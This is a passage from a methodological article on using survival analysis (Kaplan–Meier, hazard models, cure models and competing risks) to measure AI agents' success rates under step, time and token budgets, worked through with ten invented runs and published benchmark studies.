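This is the average number of steps a run with a 100-step cap would use if nothing else interrupted it. If crashes and safety stops no longer interfere, 1,000 more runs should take about 63,600 steps, rather than the 43,700 suggested by the plain average of the observed times.

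Kaplan and Meier, following Irwin, advise reporting S(L) together with the restricted mean. With the restricted mean alone, an agent that solves a few tasks very quickly can look the same as one that solves many tasks slowly. Talokar and colleagues use the area under F instead of S, so that a higher number means earlier success.

### Comparing two agents with the log-rank test

The *log-rank test* checks whether the success curves of two agents differ by more than chance. At each success time, it compares agent A's successes with the number expected if both agents had the same hazard. If 8 runs by A and 4 by B are at risk and one run succeeds, A's expected number of successes is 8/12. The test adds up the differences between A's observed and expected successes over all success times, then divides the square of this sum by the sum's variance. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

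The test compares the whole curves, so it can detect a difference in speed between agents that end at the same success rate, like GPT 5.4 in the two harnesses that Buchanan and colleagues compared. It can miss a real difference if the curves cross, because one agent's early lead and the other's late lead cancel out.

### When the estimate equals the plain success rate

Suppose that n runs share one cap c, D of them succeed and none stops early. Runs then leave the at-risk set before the cap only by succeeding. The number left after one success time, r_j − d_j, is therefore the number at risk at the next one, r_(j+1). The product becomes

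S(c) = (r₂ / r₁) × (r₃ / r₂) × … × ((n − D) / r_m)

where m is the number of success times. Every numerator except the last cancels with the next denominator, and r₁ = n, so

S(c) = (n − D) / n and F(c) = D / n

This is the plain success fraction, and by the same argument, so is F(t) at any budget t if no run stopped without success before t. Greenwood's formula then also reduces to the ordinary variance of a proportion, S(1 − S)/n. None of the ten invented runs stopped without success before step 12, so F(12) is 1/10.

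Several recent studies of AI agents give every run the same limit. Talokar and colleagues allow up to ten attack strategies per request and treat every request that survives all ten as right-censored at 10. Their estimate at ten strategies is therefore the share of requests for which an attack succeeded. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* has a shared limit of 20 steps. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) gives all agents the same final minute in a version of the marshmallow test, where they can eat now or wait for a larger reward. The survival curves in these studies show timing well, but at the shared limit they give the same estimate as the raw proportion unless some runs drop out earlier.

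*CheckerBench* (2026) calculates success rates at several budgets without survival analysis. It applies cutoffs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes to finished recordings of agents working on 300 programming tasks, excluding time spent queuing for computing resources or during maintenance. A run counts as a success at a cutoff only if the agent had completed a correct result by then, and all 300 tasks stay in the denominator. If every run had at least 50 minutes available, Kaplan–Meier would give the same success rates.

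Estimating the chance of success at a short budget from longer runs assumes, with or without Kaplan–Meier, that the agent would act the same way under the short budget. An agent that knows it has 50 minutes may plan differently from one that knows it has 10. The estimate at 10 minutes is then the chance that the agent succeeds in the first 10 minutes of a longer run, which may be lower than its chance if it knew it had only 10 minutes.

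The method changes the result at a given budget only when some runs are interrupted before that budget, and the size of the change depends on when the interruptions happen. The Terminal-Bench agent from earlier loses 27% of its runs to infrastructure failures and passes half of the others. If the infrastructure failures are all login errors at step 0, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 50%, the same as if the evaluator had excluded those runs, because they were never at risk. If they are all crashes just before the time limit, after the last success, the estimate is 36.5%, the same as if the evaluator had counted them as failed attempts. Crashes between these two times give an estimate between 36.5% and 50%. An evaluator who records only the number of infrastructure failures, not their times, can't tell these cases apart.

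When caps differ between runs, the change can be much larger. In a toy example from Nagpal, only three of eight model outputs ended before they filled the context window. Dropping the five cut-off outputs gives an estimate of 100% for the share of outputs that are at most 256 tokens long. Counting them as finished gives 87.5%, and Kaplan–Meier gives 45.3%.

### Several runs of the same task

The intervals so far assume that runs are independent, but benchmarks usually run each task several times, and an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. Ten runs on each of five tasks therefore give less information about the agent's general ability than one run on each of 50 tasks.

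With m runs per task, the variance of a plain success rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if all runs were independent, where ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. Talokar and colleagues use 176 requests, made up of four wordings of each of 44 harmful requests. If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 2.5, and the 176 requests give about as much information as 70 independent ones. Their formulas assume independent instances, so the intervals around their curves are probably too narrow if each wording counts as an instance.

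A simple remedy is to resample whole tasks. For a benchmark with 89 tasks, such as Terminal-Bench, the procedure is:

1. Draw 89 tasks at random with replacement, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all.
2. Include all runs of each drawn task, once for every time the task was drawn, and compute F(t) from them.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

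Drawing individual runs instead would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow again. With only three or four tasks, resampling can't help much, because it's hard to estimate how much tasks vary from so few. If an evaluator cares only about these particular tasks, rather than similar tasks in general, the differences between tasks are not a source of random variation. The right procedure is then to keep every task and resample the runs within it.

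### Tasks with different caps

Pooling can distort the estimate as well as its interval. When each task has its own time limit, as on Terminal-Bench, the tasks with long limits may well be the hard ones. Late in the pooled curve, only runs of those tasks are still at risk, and the estimator applies their success rate to the unfinished runs of the other tasks.

Suppose that 100 runs on easy tasks have a cap of 10 steps and 100 runs on hard tasks have a cap of 100 steps. Half of the easy runs succeed. None of the hard runs succeeds in the first 10 steps, but 20 succeed later. In the pooled data, S(10) is 150/200, or 0.75. Only the 100 hard runs continue past step 10, and 80 of them never succeed, so S(100) is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 and F(100) is 0.40. This estimate assumes that the 50 capped easy runs would have succeeded at the same 20% rate as the hard runs if they had continued to step 100.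 The true rate could be much higher because their tasks are easier.

The pooled estimate can even lie outside the range of the two groups' true success rates. Suppose that the capped easy runs would never have succeeded, and that 50 of the hard runs succeed after step 10 instead of 20. Both groups' true success rate by step 100 is then 50%, but the pooled estimate is 1 − 0.75 × 0.50, or 62.5%. Kaplan and Meier warned of this in 1958. They suggested grouping the items by their limits, estimating a curve for each group and comparing the curves. If the curves differ clearly at budgets that all groups reached, pooling is unsafe. The overall success rate at such a budget is then the average of the groups' rates, weighted by their numbers of runs. For the easy and hard tasks together, F(10) is 0.25, but there is no sound estimate of F(100) for the easy ones.

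Fitting a separate curve for each task fails when there are few runs per task. With a single run, the estimated success rate at step 100 is 1 if the run succeeds, 0 if it reaches the cap, and undefined if it stops early. Averaging the defined values for the ten invented runs gives 4/6, the same score as dropping the runs that stopped early. Kaplan and Meier point out that averages of estimates from very small samples are biased for this reason.

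Another option is to measure time as a share of each task's limit. Every run then has a cap of 1, and if no runs are stopped early, F(1) is the ordinary benchmark score. But half the limit can mean five minutes on one task and an hour on another, and the curve depends on how generous each limit is.

### Nothing beyond the longest run

When the longest run stops without success, Kaplan and Meier leave the survival curve S undefined after that point and say only that it lies between 0 and its last value. For the ten runs, the success rate by step 200 could therefore be anything from 0.58 to 1. Some versions of the estimator, including Efron's, set S to 0 after the last observation even if it is censored, which would mean that runs 9 and 10 succeed immediately after the cap. Extending the last step of the curve to the right instead assumes that no run would succeed after step 60. The data support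 neither assumption, and narrowing the range requires a model of how the hazard continues after step 100.

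## Models of time to success and what they say beyond the budget

A parametric model assumes that the hazard follows a formula with one or two unknown numbers. Once an evaluator has estimated those numbers, the formula gives a hazard for every step, including the steps after the cap. But an estimate beyond the cap depends on the choice of formula at least as much as on the runs.

### The censored likelihood

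The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the numbers that make the observed runs as probable as possible. To succeed at time t, a run has to get that far without success and then succeed, so it contributes the hazard times the survival function. A run that stopped at time t without success contributes the survival function alone. With tᵢ for the observed time of run i and Δᵢ for its flag, the likelihood is

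L = product over all runs of h(tᵢ)^Δᵢ × S(tᵢ)

When time is counted in whole steps, a success at step t contributes h(t) × S(t − 1) to the likelihood, because the run went without success only through step t − 1. Jiang and colleagues use this likelihood for language model answers, with one hazard for right answers and another for wrong ones.

Run 2, which crashed at step 15, contributes S(15). Counting it as a failure would mean using S(100) instead, and dropping it would mean using 1.

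The formula leaves out the probability that a run crashed at the time it did. Under independent censoring, this omission doesn't bias the estimates, because that probability doesn't depend on the hazard of success. But if agents crash more often when they are stuck, a parametric model gives biased estimates, just as Kaplan–Meier does.

### A constant hazard

The simplest formula is a hazard h that is the same at every step. The ten invented runs lasted 437 steps in all. The agent succeeded on four of these steps and not on the other 433, so

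L = h⁴ × (1 − h)⁴³³

To find the maximum, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

4/h − 433/(1 − h) = 0, so h = 4/437 ≈ 0.0092

The model's estimate of the chance of success at each step is the number of successes divided by the total number of steps observed, here 4/437. The estimated success rate by step 100 is then 1 − (1 − 4/437)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.60, close to the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 0.58. Unlike Kaplan–Meier, the model also gives an estimate for step 200, which is 0.84.

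The number of successes determines how precise the estimate is. With D successes, the standard error of the logarithm of h is about 1/√D, here 0.5. This gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.29 to 0.91 for F(100) and 0.50 to 0.99 for F(200). The Kaplan–Meier interval for F(100) is slightly wider, at 0.25 to 0.93. The model's two intervals don't account for the possibility that the hazard isn't constant.

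One check is to estimate the hazard separately for early and late steps. The ten runs have three successes in 327 steps up to step 50 and one success in 110 steps after that, or about 0.009 per step in both periods. The close match is partly luck, since the second figure comes from a single success.

When the assumption is wrong, data from late in a run distort the estimate for early steps. If runs 9 and 10 had continued to step 200 without success, the estimated hazard would fall to 4/637 and F(100) would drop from 0.60 to 0.47, even though the data for the first 100 steps would be the same. The Kaplan–Meier estimate would still be 0.58.

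### Expected running time

With a constant hazard, the average time to success is 1/h, or 437/4 ≈ 109 steps. Optimisation researchers have used this average for decades to compare randomised algorithms that search for the best input to a function, measuring time in function evaluations. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), which describes a platform for such comparisons, traces the measure to a 1997 paper by Price. It became known as "expected running time" (ERT) in 2009. *Switching between Numerical Black-box Optimization Algorithms with Warm-starting Policies* (2022) writes it as the sum of min(T, B) over all runs, where B is the budget, divided by the number of successful runs.

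These researchers usually interpret the number in a way that doesn't require a constant hazard. Suppose that somebody starts a new run whenever one ends without success. If a share p of runs succeed, the expected total time is

average length of a successful run + (1 − p)/p × average length of an unsuccessful run

For the ten runs, this is 31.75 + 1.5 × 51.67 ≈ 109 steps, the same as before. This figure estimates the total steps used when restarting until a run succeeds, if crashes, safety stops and caps remain as common as they were in these runs. It doesn't predict what a single run would do after step 100.

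The result therefore depends on the stopping rule. Hansen and colleagues warn that a cap imposed only for the benchmark can make an algorithm look worse than it is, especially when fewer than half of its runs succeed. They also point out that 4 successes in 15 runs do not differ significantly from none in 15.

With no successes, the formula divides by zero. If the hazard is constant, an evaluator can then say with 95% confidence only that the expected running time exceeds about a third of the total time spent. *SQG-Differential Evolution for difficult optimization problems under a tight function evaluation budget* (2017) concludes that it must exceed the whole total. That is too strong, because even if the true expected running time equals the total, there is a 37% chance of seeing no success.

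Some researchers have replaced the missing times with assumed values. An older measure called SP1 divides the average length of the successful runs by the success rate, which gives 79 steps for the ten runs. According to *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021), this assumes that unsuccessful runs take as long on average as successful ones. *Geometric Probing for Algorithm Selection in Continuous Black-Box Optimization* (2026) uses a relative version of ERT. If an algorithm never succeeds on a problem, the paper assigns it ten times the worst value that any algorithm achieved on any problem.

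A similar penalty is standard in research on solvers, programs for problems such as finding values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. The usual score is PAR10, the average running time with each timeout counted as ten times the cutoff. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) justifies the penalty on the grounds that a timeout leaves the problem unsolved and should be avoided by all means. PAR10 reflects how bad a timeout is for the user and isn't meant to estimate how long the solver would have needed.

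*Run2Survive* (2020) first predicts each solver's running time with survival forests, which combine many decision trees fitted to censored data, and then chooses a solver by its expected PAR10 score. It compares this approach with methods that drop the timeouts, record them as finishing at the cutoff, or record them as ten times the cutoff, as PAR10 does.

### Hazards that rise or fall

An agent that has to explore a large code base before it can fix anything may have a low hazard at first and a higher one later. An agent that either sees the solution quickly or goes round in circles has a falling hazard. The Weibull model allows for both with a second number, the shape k:

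S(t) = exp(−(t/b)^k)

h(t) = (k/b) × (t/b)^(k − 1)

The hazard rises if k is above 1, falls if k is below 1 and is constant if k = 1. The scale b is the time by which 63% of runs have succeeded.

For the ten runs, the maximum-likelihood estimate of k is 1.23, so the estimated hazard rises slightly. The fitted model gives F(100) = 0.65 and F(200) = 0.91. But with only four successes, the 95% interval for k runs from about 0.6 to 2.7, so the data don't show whether the hazard rises or falls. Refitting b with k fixed at 0.6 gives F(200) = 0.65, while fixing k at 2.7 gives almost 1.

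### Runs that can never succeed

Under a constant hazard or a Weibull model, every run would succeed eventually. This is implausible if some runs are on tasks that the agent can't do at all. A *cure model* adds a fraction π of runs that never succeed:

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S₀(t)

Here S₀ is the survival function of the other runs. The name comes from medicine, where cured patients never relapse. It is confusing for agents, because the "cured" runs are the ones that would never succeed.

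The table shows several models fitted to the ten runs. Both cure models give the other runs a constant hazard.

| Model | F(100) | F(200) | Success eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan–Meier | 0.58 | 0.58 to 1 | 0.58 to 1 |
| Constant hazard | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Weibull, k = 1.23 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Cure model, π = 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Cure model, π = 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The likelihood is highest for a cure model in which the share of runs that can never succeed, π, is about 0.2, but it hardly changes with π. A model with π = 0.3 fits the data as well as one in which every run eventually succeeds, and π = 0.5 makes the data only about a quarter less probable than the best value. The models' predicted probabilities of success differ by at most 0.10 at step 100 and 0.24 at step 200, and the data give no good reason to prefer one model over another.

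Thousands of runs would give a more precise estimate of π, but only because the evaluator had assumed a formula for the hazard of runs that eventually succeed. If that hazard can take any form, a run that will succeed at step 5,000 looks the same at step 100 as one that never will. Letting some runs continue for much longer is more reliable. Buchanan and colleagues did this by giving agents up to 32 times the usual limit, and their coverage curves levelled off, as a cure model predicts. Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by predicting only for budgets up to the token limit in their data.

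*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent, Model E, that used large numbers of tokens on cybersecurity tasks it failed in a benchmark called Cybench. The evaluators used the finished runs to simulate smaller token budgets, much as *CheckerBench* does with time. Raising the simulated budget substantially brought almost no further successes, so Model E may have been wasting tokens rather than running short of them. Because the simulation covers only budgets up to the real one, this result makes success with a larger budget less likely but doesn't rule it out.

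### Falling hazards from mixed tasks

A falling hazard doesn't have to mean that an agent's chances get worse during a run. Suppose that half of the runs are on easy tasks with a constant hazard of 0.10 per step and the other half are on hard tasks with a constant hazard of 0.01. The runs on easy tasks succeed sooner and leave the at-risk set, so hard tasks make up more and more of it:

| Steps completed | Share of easy tasks among runs still going | Pooled hazard at the next step |
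|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.055 |
| 10 | 28% | 0.035 |
| 20 | 13% | 0.022 |
| 50 | 1% | 0.011 |

The pooled hazard at each step is the average of the two hazards, weighted by these shares. It falls to a fifth of its initial value even though each run's hazard stays constant. A Weibull model fitted to all these runs together would give k below 1, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the agent gets stuck.

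Mixing easy and hard tasks also makes extrapolation from short runs too optimistic. If the cap had been 10 steps, fitting a constant-hazard model to the pooled runs would give a hazard of about 0.046 per step and a predicted success rate of 99% by step 100. The true rate is only 82%, because nearly all of the runs remaining by then are on hard tasks.

The same objection applies to expected running time (ERT). *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems* (2017) calls it "very questionable" to calculate ERT from different versions of a problem and recommends at least five to ten runs on each version. Hansen and colleagues do combine versions, treating them as repetitions of one problem, but they acknowledge that a single version much harder than the others would dominate the average.

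If some tasks have a hazard of 0, the mixture becomes a cure model. A run may have no chance of success because the agent cannot do the task or because of a bad start, such as an early mistake that the agent never notices. Restarting can help only in the second case. An evaluator needs several runs of the same task to tell the two apart.

### Regression on the hazard

Regression deals with mixed tasks by letting the hazard depend on known features of a run, such as the type of task or the model. *Discrete-time hazard regression* uses the logarithm of the odds of success at each step:

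ln(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = α_t + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The numbers α_t describe how the hazard changes over time, and each β describes the effect of a feature x. To fit the model, an evaluator makes a table with one row for each step of each run, marks the rows in which a run succeeded, and applies ordinary logistic regression. The ten invented runs would give 437 rows, four of them marked. A run that crashed at step 15 gives 15 unmarked rows, so the regression's likelihood is the censored likelihood in another form.

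Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung used this method in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. The event is giving in, by taking one marshmallow instead of waiting 20 steps for two. They tested eight language models under 64 conditions, made up of every combination of four settings:

- whether agents could see what other agents did
- whether the prompt gave the agent the role of a child, an adult, a senior or no particular age
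- whether the agent craved, liked or was neutral about sweets, or had no stated taste
- whether it had to question itself before acting or could choose to.

The agents gave in during 14,025 of 84,540 runs, or 16.6%. The paper's figure of 17.6% is probably an average over conditions. In about 6% of runs, the agent gave in at the first opportunity. The paper also reports a median time of about 17 steps, but this can't be a median in the usual survival sense, since the agent never gave in during more than 80% of runs.

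The same three researchers had run 19,200 similar trials for *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, using only one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table compares the odds ratios, e^β, from the two studies. A value above 1 means the first condition raises the odds of giving in at each step.

| Comparison | Eight models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
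|---|---|---|
| Child vs adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
| Senior vs adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| Neutral about sweets vs craving them | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Self-questioning required vs optional | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Alone vs seeing other agents | 0.99 | 0.78 |

An odds ratio applies to every step, so its effect builds up over a run. If an agent in the adult role had a hazard of 0.5% per step, it would have about a 10% chance of giving in over 20 steps. An odds ratio of 8.65 would raise the hazard to 4.2% per step and the chance over 20 steps to 57%.

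Seeing other agents made almost no difference on average across the eight models, but it raised Gemini's odds of giving in. An average over models can hide an effect that matters for one of them. The models also differed in when they gave in. GPT-4o-mini had a low and nearly flat hazard, Gemini gave in mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B had a second rise in the last few steps. The regression cannot describe these differences in shape because it uses the same α_t for all eight models and only shifts the curve up or down for each one. It would need a separate set of time effects for each group of models.

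The *Cox model* is similar but works with the hazard itself:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀ is a baseline hazard that can have any shape. To estimate the effects, the method takes each success and calculates the probability that this run succeeded rather than another run in the at-risk set. Suppose that 8 runs by agent A and 4 by agent B are at risk when one succeeds. If A's hazard is twice B's, the chance that the success is A's is 16/(16 + 4), or 80%. The baseline hazard cancels out of this calculation, so the method needs no formula for it. Without a formula, the Cox model can't estimate the hazard at steps beyond the data.

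It also assumes proportional hazards, meaning that a feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every step. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) tested this in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, using conversations in which nine language models faced up to eight attempts to talk them out of a correct answer. They treated the first wrong answer as the event. An abrupt change between one user message and the next raised the hazard, but the size of the effect varied from turn to turn, which violates the assumption.

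They compared the Cox model with *accelerated failure time* models, in which a feature stretches or shortens the time to the event instead of multiplying the hazard. Both ranked conversations by risk about equally well. The accelerated failure time models had about half the error on a measure of how far predicted probabilities are from outcomes (0.18 compared with 0.34).

This advantage is doubtful, however. One model has an error of exactly 0 at the eighth turn, although 52 of the 140 test conversations never reached a wrong answer. The calculation probably left out those 52 conversations, which would favor any model that predicts failure for every conversation. The accelerated failure time models also use summaries of each conversation, including the total change in topic, which tends to grow with the conversation's length. If the summaries cover the conversation only up to the first wrong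 answer, they contain partial information about when that answer came. An evaluator who predicts an agent's success from the total number of commands in its run would make the same mistake.

### Half-lives measured in human time

A better-known use of survival analysis for AI agents instead models how success rates fall as tasks get longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) reanalyses tests by the research organisation METR, which records how long each task takes a human. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks should then succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks.

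In Ord's model, time is the length of the task and the event is failure, so success becomes less likely as time increases. The models above instead use the agent's effort as time and success as the event, so success becomes more likely. METR's (2026) "time horizon", the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, measures the amount of human labour the agent can replace. METR stresses that it isn't how long the agent can work independently.

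The likelihood also differs. If S(ℓ) is the chance of success on a task of length ℓ, each success contributes S(ℓ) and each failure contributes 1 − S(ℓ). The likelihood has no hazard term, because nobody observes when an attempt fails. It also has no term for an attempt that stopped early, so someone has to score an interrupted run as a success or a failure before including it in the analysis.

Ord's model predicts that the task length for an 80% success rate is 0.32 times the length for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers within the margin of error. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull model to METR's data and found k below 1, meaning a falling hazard, for every AI model. k was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord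 accepted that the hazard probably falls.

Hamilton suggests that agents get better as a task goes on, perhaps by correcting their errors. But a mix of tasks could produce the same result. Ord had noted in 2025 that some tasks may be harder than others per minute of human time, in which case the combined hazard would fall even if it were constant for each task. Pooling people of different ability could similarly explain the low value for humans.

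These models also agree where there is plenty of data and diverge elsewhere. Hamilton's Weibull model and METR's logistic model each fit seven of the AI models better than the other did. METR (2026) later found that the two predict results on unseen groups of tasks about equally well. Yet according to Ord, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull model as under the logistic model.

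## Runs that end in a wrong answer or a safety stop

The methods so far treat every run that doesn't succeed as interrupted. But an agent that submits a wrong final answer at step 30 hasn't been interrupted. If the benchmark accepts only one answer per run, the run is over and more time would not help.

A wrong answer or safety stop that ends a run is a *competing event*, meaning that the run can no longer succeed. Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, give the example of a patient who dies of cancer and so can never die of heart disease. Death is also a competing event in registries of artificial hips, because surgeons cannot replace the implant of a patient who has died. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* explains that treating these deaths as censoring makes the estimated risk of a replacement too high.

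Whether a stop counts as a competing event depends on the rules of the test and the question the evaluator wants to answer. If an agent may submit again after a wrong answer, the run is still at risk. A crash usually counts as censoring, since the agent could have continued on a working machine. A safety stop counts as a competing event if the evaluator regards the safety system as part of what is being tested, and as censoring otherwise.

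### Cause-specific hazards and cumulative incidence

Let V be the time at which a run reaches its first real ending, and let J be the type of ending, with 1 for success and 2 for the competing event. The *cause-specific hazard* of ending k is the chance that a run ends in that way at time t, among runs that have not yet ended in either way:

h_k(t) = P(V = t, J = k | V ≥ t)

Both hazards refer to the same at-risk set. Let Q(t) be the probability that a run has reached neither ending by time t. To get that far, it has to avoid both endings at every step:

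Q(t) = (1 − h₁(1) − h₂(1)) × … × (1 − h₁(t) − h₂(t))

The *cumulative incidence* F_k(t) is the probability that a run has ended in way k by time t. For each step, multiply the chance of getting there without an ending by the hazard at that step, then add up the results:

F_k(t) = Q(0) × h_k(1) + Q(1) × h_k(2) + … + Q(t − 1) × h_k(t)

The three probabilities F₁, F₂ and Q always add up to 1, so 1 − F₁ includes both the runs still going and, as *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* points out, those that have already had the competing event.

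### The Aalen–Johansen estimator

The Aalen–Johansen estimator replaces the hazards in these formulas with observed fractions. It starts with Q = 1 and F₁ = F₂ = 0. At each step where a run succeeds or has the competing event, the evaluator does the following:

1. Count the runs at risk, r, the successes, d₁, and the competing events, d₂.
2. Add Q × d₁/r to F₁ and Q × d₂/r to F₂, using the value of Q from just before this step.
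3. Subtract both amounts from Q.

A crash adds nothing to F₁ or F₂. It only reduces the number at risk at later steps.

In the table of the ten invented runs, the safety stops of runs 4 and 7 count as competing events. The two crashes are still censored.

| Step | Ending | At risk | Amount moved | Success F₁ | Safety stop F₂ | Unfinished Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | success | 10 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 0 | 0.9000 |
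| 20 | success | 8 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0 | 0.7875 |
| 25 | safety stop | 7 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.1125 | 0.6750 |
| 35 | success | 5 | 0.1350 | 0.3475 | 0.1125 | 0.5400 |
| 40 | safety stop | 4 | 0.1350 | 0.3475 | 0.2475 | 0.4050 |
| 60 | success | 3 | 0.1350 | 0.4825 | 0.2475 | 0.2700 |

By step 100, the estimated probabilities are 0.4825 for success, 0.2475 for a safety stop, and 0.27 for being unfinished. Under Efron's weighting, only the weight of the two crashed runs is redistributed to the runs still in progress. After the second crash, each remaining run counts as 1.35 runs, so the two that reached the cap together count as 2.7 of the ten runs.

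If no runs had been censored before step 100, each estimate would equal the share of runs with that ending. A benchmark that gives every run the same limit and loses none to crashes can therefore simply count wrong answers as failures.

### Why Kaplan–Meier gives a higher success rate

With the safety stops censored, the Kaplan–Meier estimate for the same ten runs was 0.58. Both estimators use the same hazard of success at every step, for example 1/5 at step 35. Aalen–Johansen multiplies that hazard by the share of runs that have neither succeeded nor been stopped, which is 0.675 just before step 35, but Kaplan–Meier multiplies it by 0.7875, as if run 4 were still represented among the ongoing runs.

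The whole gap of 0.0975 is the success probability that Kaplan–Meier assigns to the stopped runs. It assumes that run 4 had a 0.47 chance of succeeding after its stop and run 7 a 0.33 chance. Weighting these chances by each run's share gives 0.1125 × 0.47 + 0.135 × 0.33, or about 0.0975. None of those successes would happen with the safety system on.

This difference arises even when the two endings are unrelated. Suppose that at each step every run has a 1% chance of success and a separate 1% chance of a safety stop, regardless of its other characteristics. About 43% of runs will then succeed within 100 steps. Kaplan–Meier with safety stops censored overestimates this share at 63%, which is the share that would succeed if there were no safety stops.

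Austin and colleagues found the same pattern among patients hospitalized with heart failure. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share who would die of cardiovascular disease within five years was 43.0%, while the cumulative incidence estimate was 36.8%. They also show that the error can be spotted by adding the separate Kaplan–Meier estimates for each ending, because the sum exceeds the chance of any ending. For the ten runs, censoring the successes instead gives a 0.36 chance of a safety stop. Adding this to the 0.58 estimate for success gives 0.94, although the chance of either ending is 0.73.

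*Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends a competing-risks analysis if competing events affect more than 10% of participants or are at least as common as the event of interest. That threshold may be too high for comparing agents. The safety system stopped 3 of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs in Accelerate Bench, or 9.4%, but the model's score changed by about 6 points depending on how those runs were counted.

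### Success with and without the safety system

Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, distinguish the risk "without elimination" of competing events from the risk "under elimination". The risk without elimination is the cumulative incidence, the share of people who will have the event when competing events can also occur. The risk under elimination is the share who would have it if competing events could not occur. For the ten runs, the risk without elimination is 0.4825 and the risk under elimination is 0.58.

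The risk without elimination is the right measure for a deployment decision. A company that will run the agent with its safety filter on wants to know how often customers will get a solved task, and a stopped run doesn't give them one. For a capability assessment, the right measure is usually the risk under elimination, because the goal is to estimate what the agent could do for someone who gets around the filter or never had it.

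The estimate of 0.4825 applies to a service with safety stops but no crashes. If crashes will be just as common after release and nobody restarts the runs, crashes count as competing events too. Then no run is censored before step 100, and the estimate is the raw proportion, 4 out of 10.

| What can stop a run before the cap | Success by step 100 | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and safety stops | 0.40 | Nothing about the stopped runs |
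| Safety stops only | 0.4825 | Independent censoring for crashes |
| Neither | 0.58 | Independent censoring for crashes and safety stops |

So the crude score of 0.40 given at the start is a good answer to a narrow question, but probably not to the question readers have in mind.

The assumption in the last row is the weak one, because a safety filter reacts to what an agent is doing. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the independence of competing risks "untestable and unjustifiable", since nobody can observe when a patient who has died would have relapsed. If we drop the assumption, the ten runs show only that the success rate without safety stops is between 0.4825, if no stopped run would have succeeded, and 0.73, if all would have. Unlike doctors, evaluators of AI agents can often switch the filter off in a sandbox and see how the runs end.

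Elimination is harder to define for wrong answers than for safety stops, because evaluators can switch off a filter but have no comparable way to prevent an agent from being wrong. A grader that rejected wrong answers and let the agent continue would come close, but it would change the task by telling the agent that its answer was wrong. For a final wrong answer, cumulative incidence is normally the only sensible choice.

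The same distinction matters when comparing agents. Young and colleagues define the *total effect* of a change to include any effect it has through the competing event, and the *direct effect* to exclude it. Suppose a new harness leaves an agent's hazard of success unchanged but triggers the filter more often. Its total effect on the success rate is negative, but its direct effect could be zero.

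In Austin and colleagues' regressions on heart patients, cancer made little difference to the rate of cardiac death among those still alive (a hazard ratio of 0.96). But it clearly lowered the incidence of cardiac death (a ratio of 0.82), presumably because some patients died of cancer first. Similarly, an agent may solve few cybersecurity tasks because it is bad at them or because the filter keeps stopping it. The cause-specific hazards of success and of safety stops help distinguish these explanations, which the success rate alone cannot do.

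### Correct, incorrect and unfinished answers to MATH questions

In CRATER, their model of language model answers, Jiang and colleagues treat correct and incorrect answers as competing endings and censor responses that reach the token cap. They tested ten configurations of open Qwen and Gemma models on 2,787 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Each configuration answered every problem ten times, with a cap of 4,096 tokens. Only 3.4% of the 278,700 responses reached the cap.

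The following shares are for four of the models on the 1,387 questions that Jiang and colleagues set aside for evaluation.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Unfinished | Correct among completed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.3% | 11.7% | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% |
| Gemma4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% |

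Qwen3 14B and Qwen3.5 9B give nearly the same share of correct answers. Most of Qwen3 14B's failures are wrong answers, so a higher token cap could add at most 0.9 points. Qwen3.5 9B usually fails by running out of tokens, so a higher cap could add up to 9.7 points.

Treating incorrect answers as censored would hide this. For Qwen2.5 7B, Kaplan–Meier could then give a success rate of up to 99%, depending on when the wrong answers came. That estimate would be for a hypothetical model that keeps working whenever the real one gives a wrong answer.

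The last column of the table is the accuracy among completed answers, which at budget t is

A(t) = F₁(t) / (F₁(t) + F₂(t))

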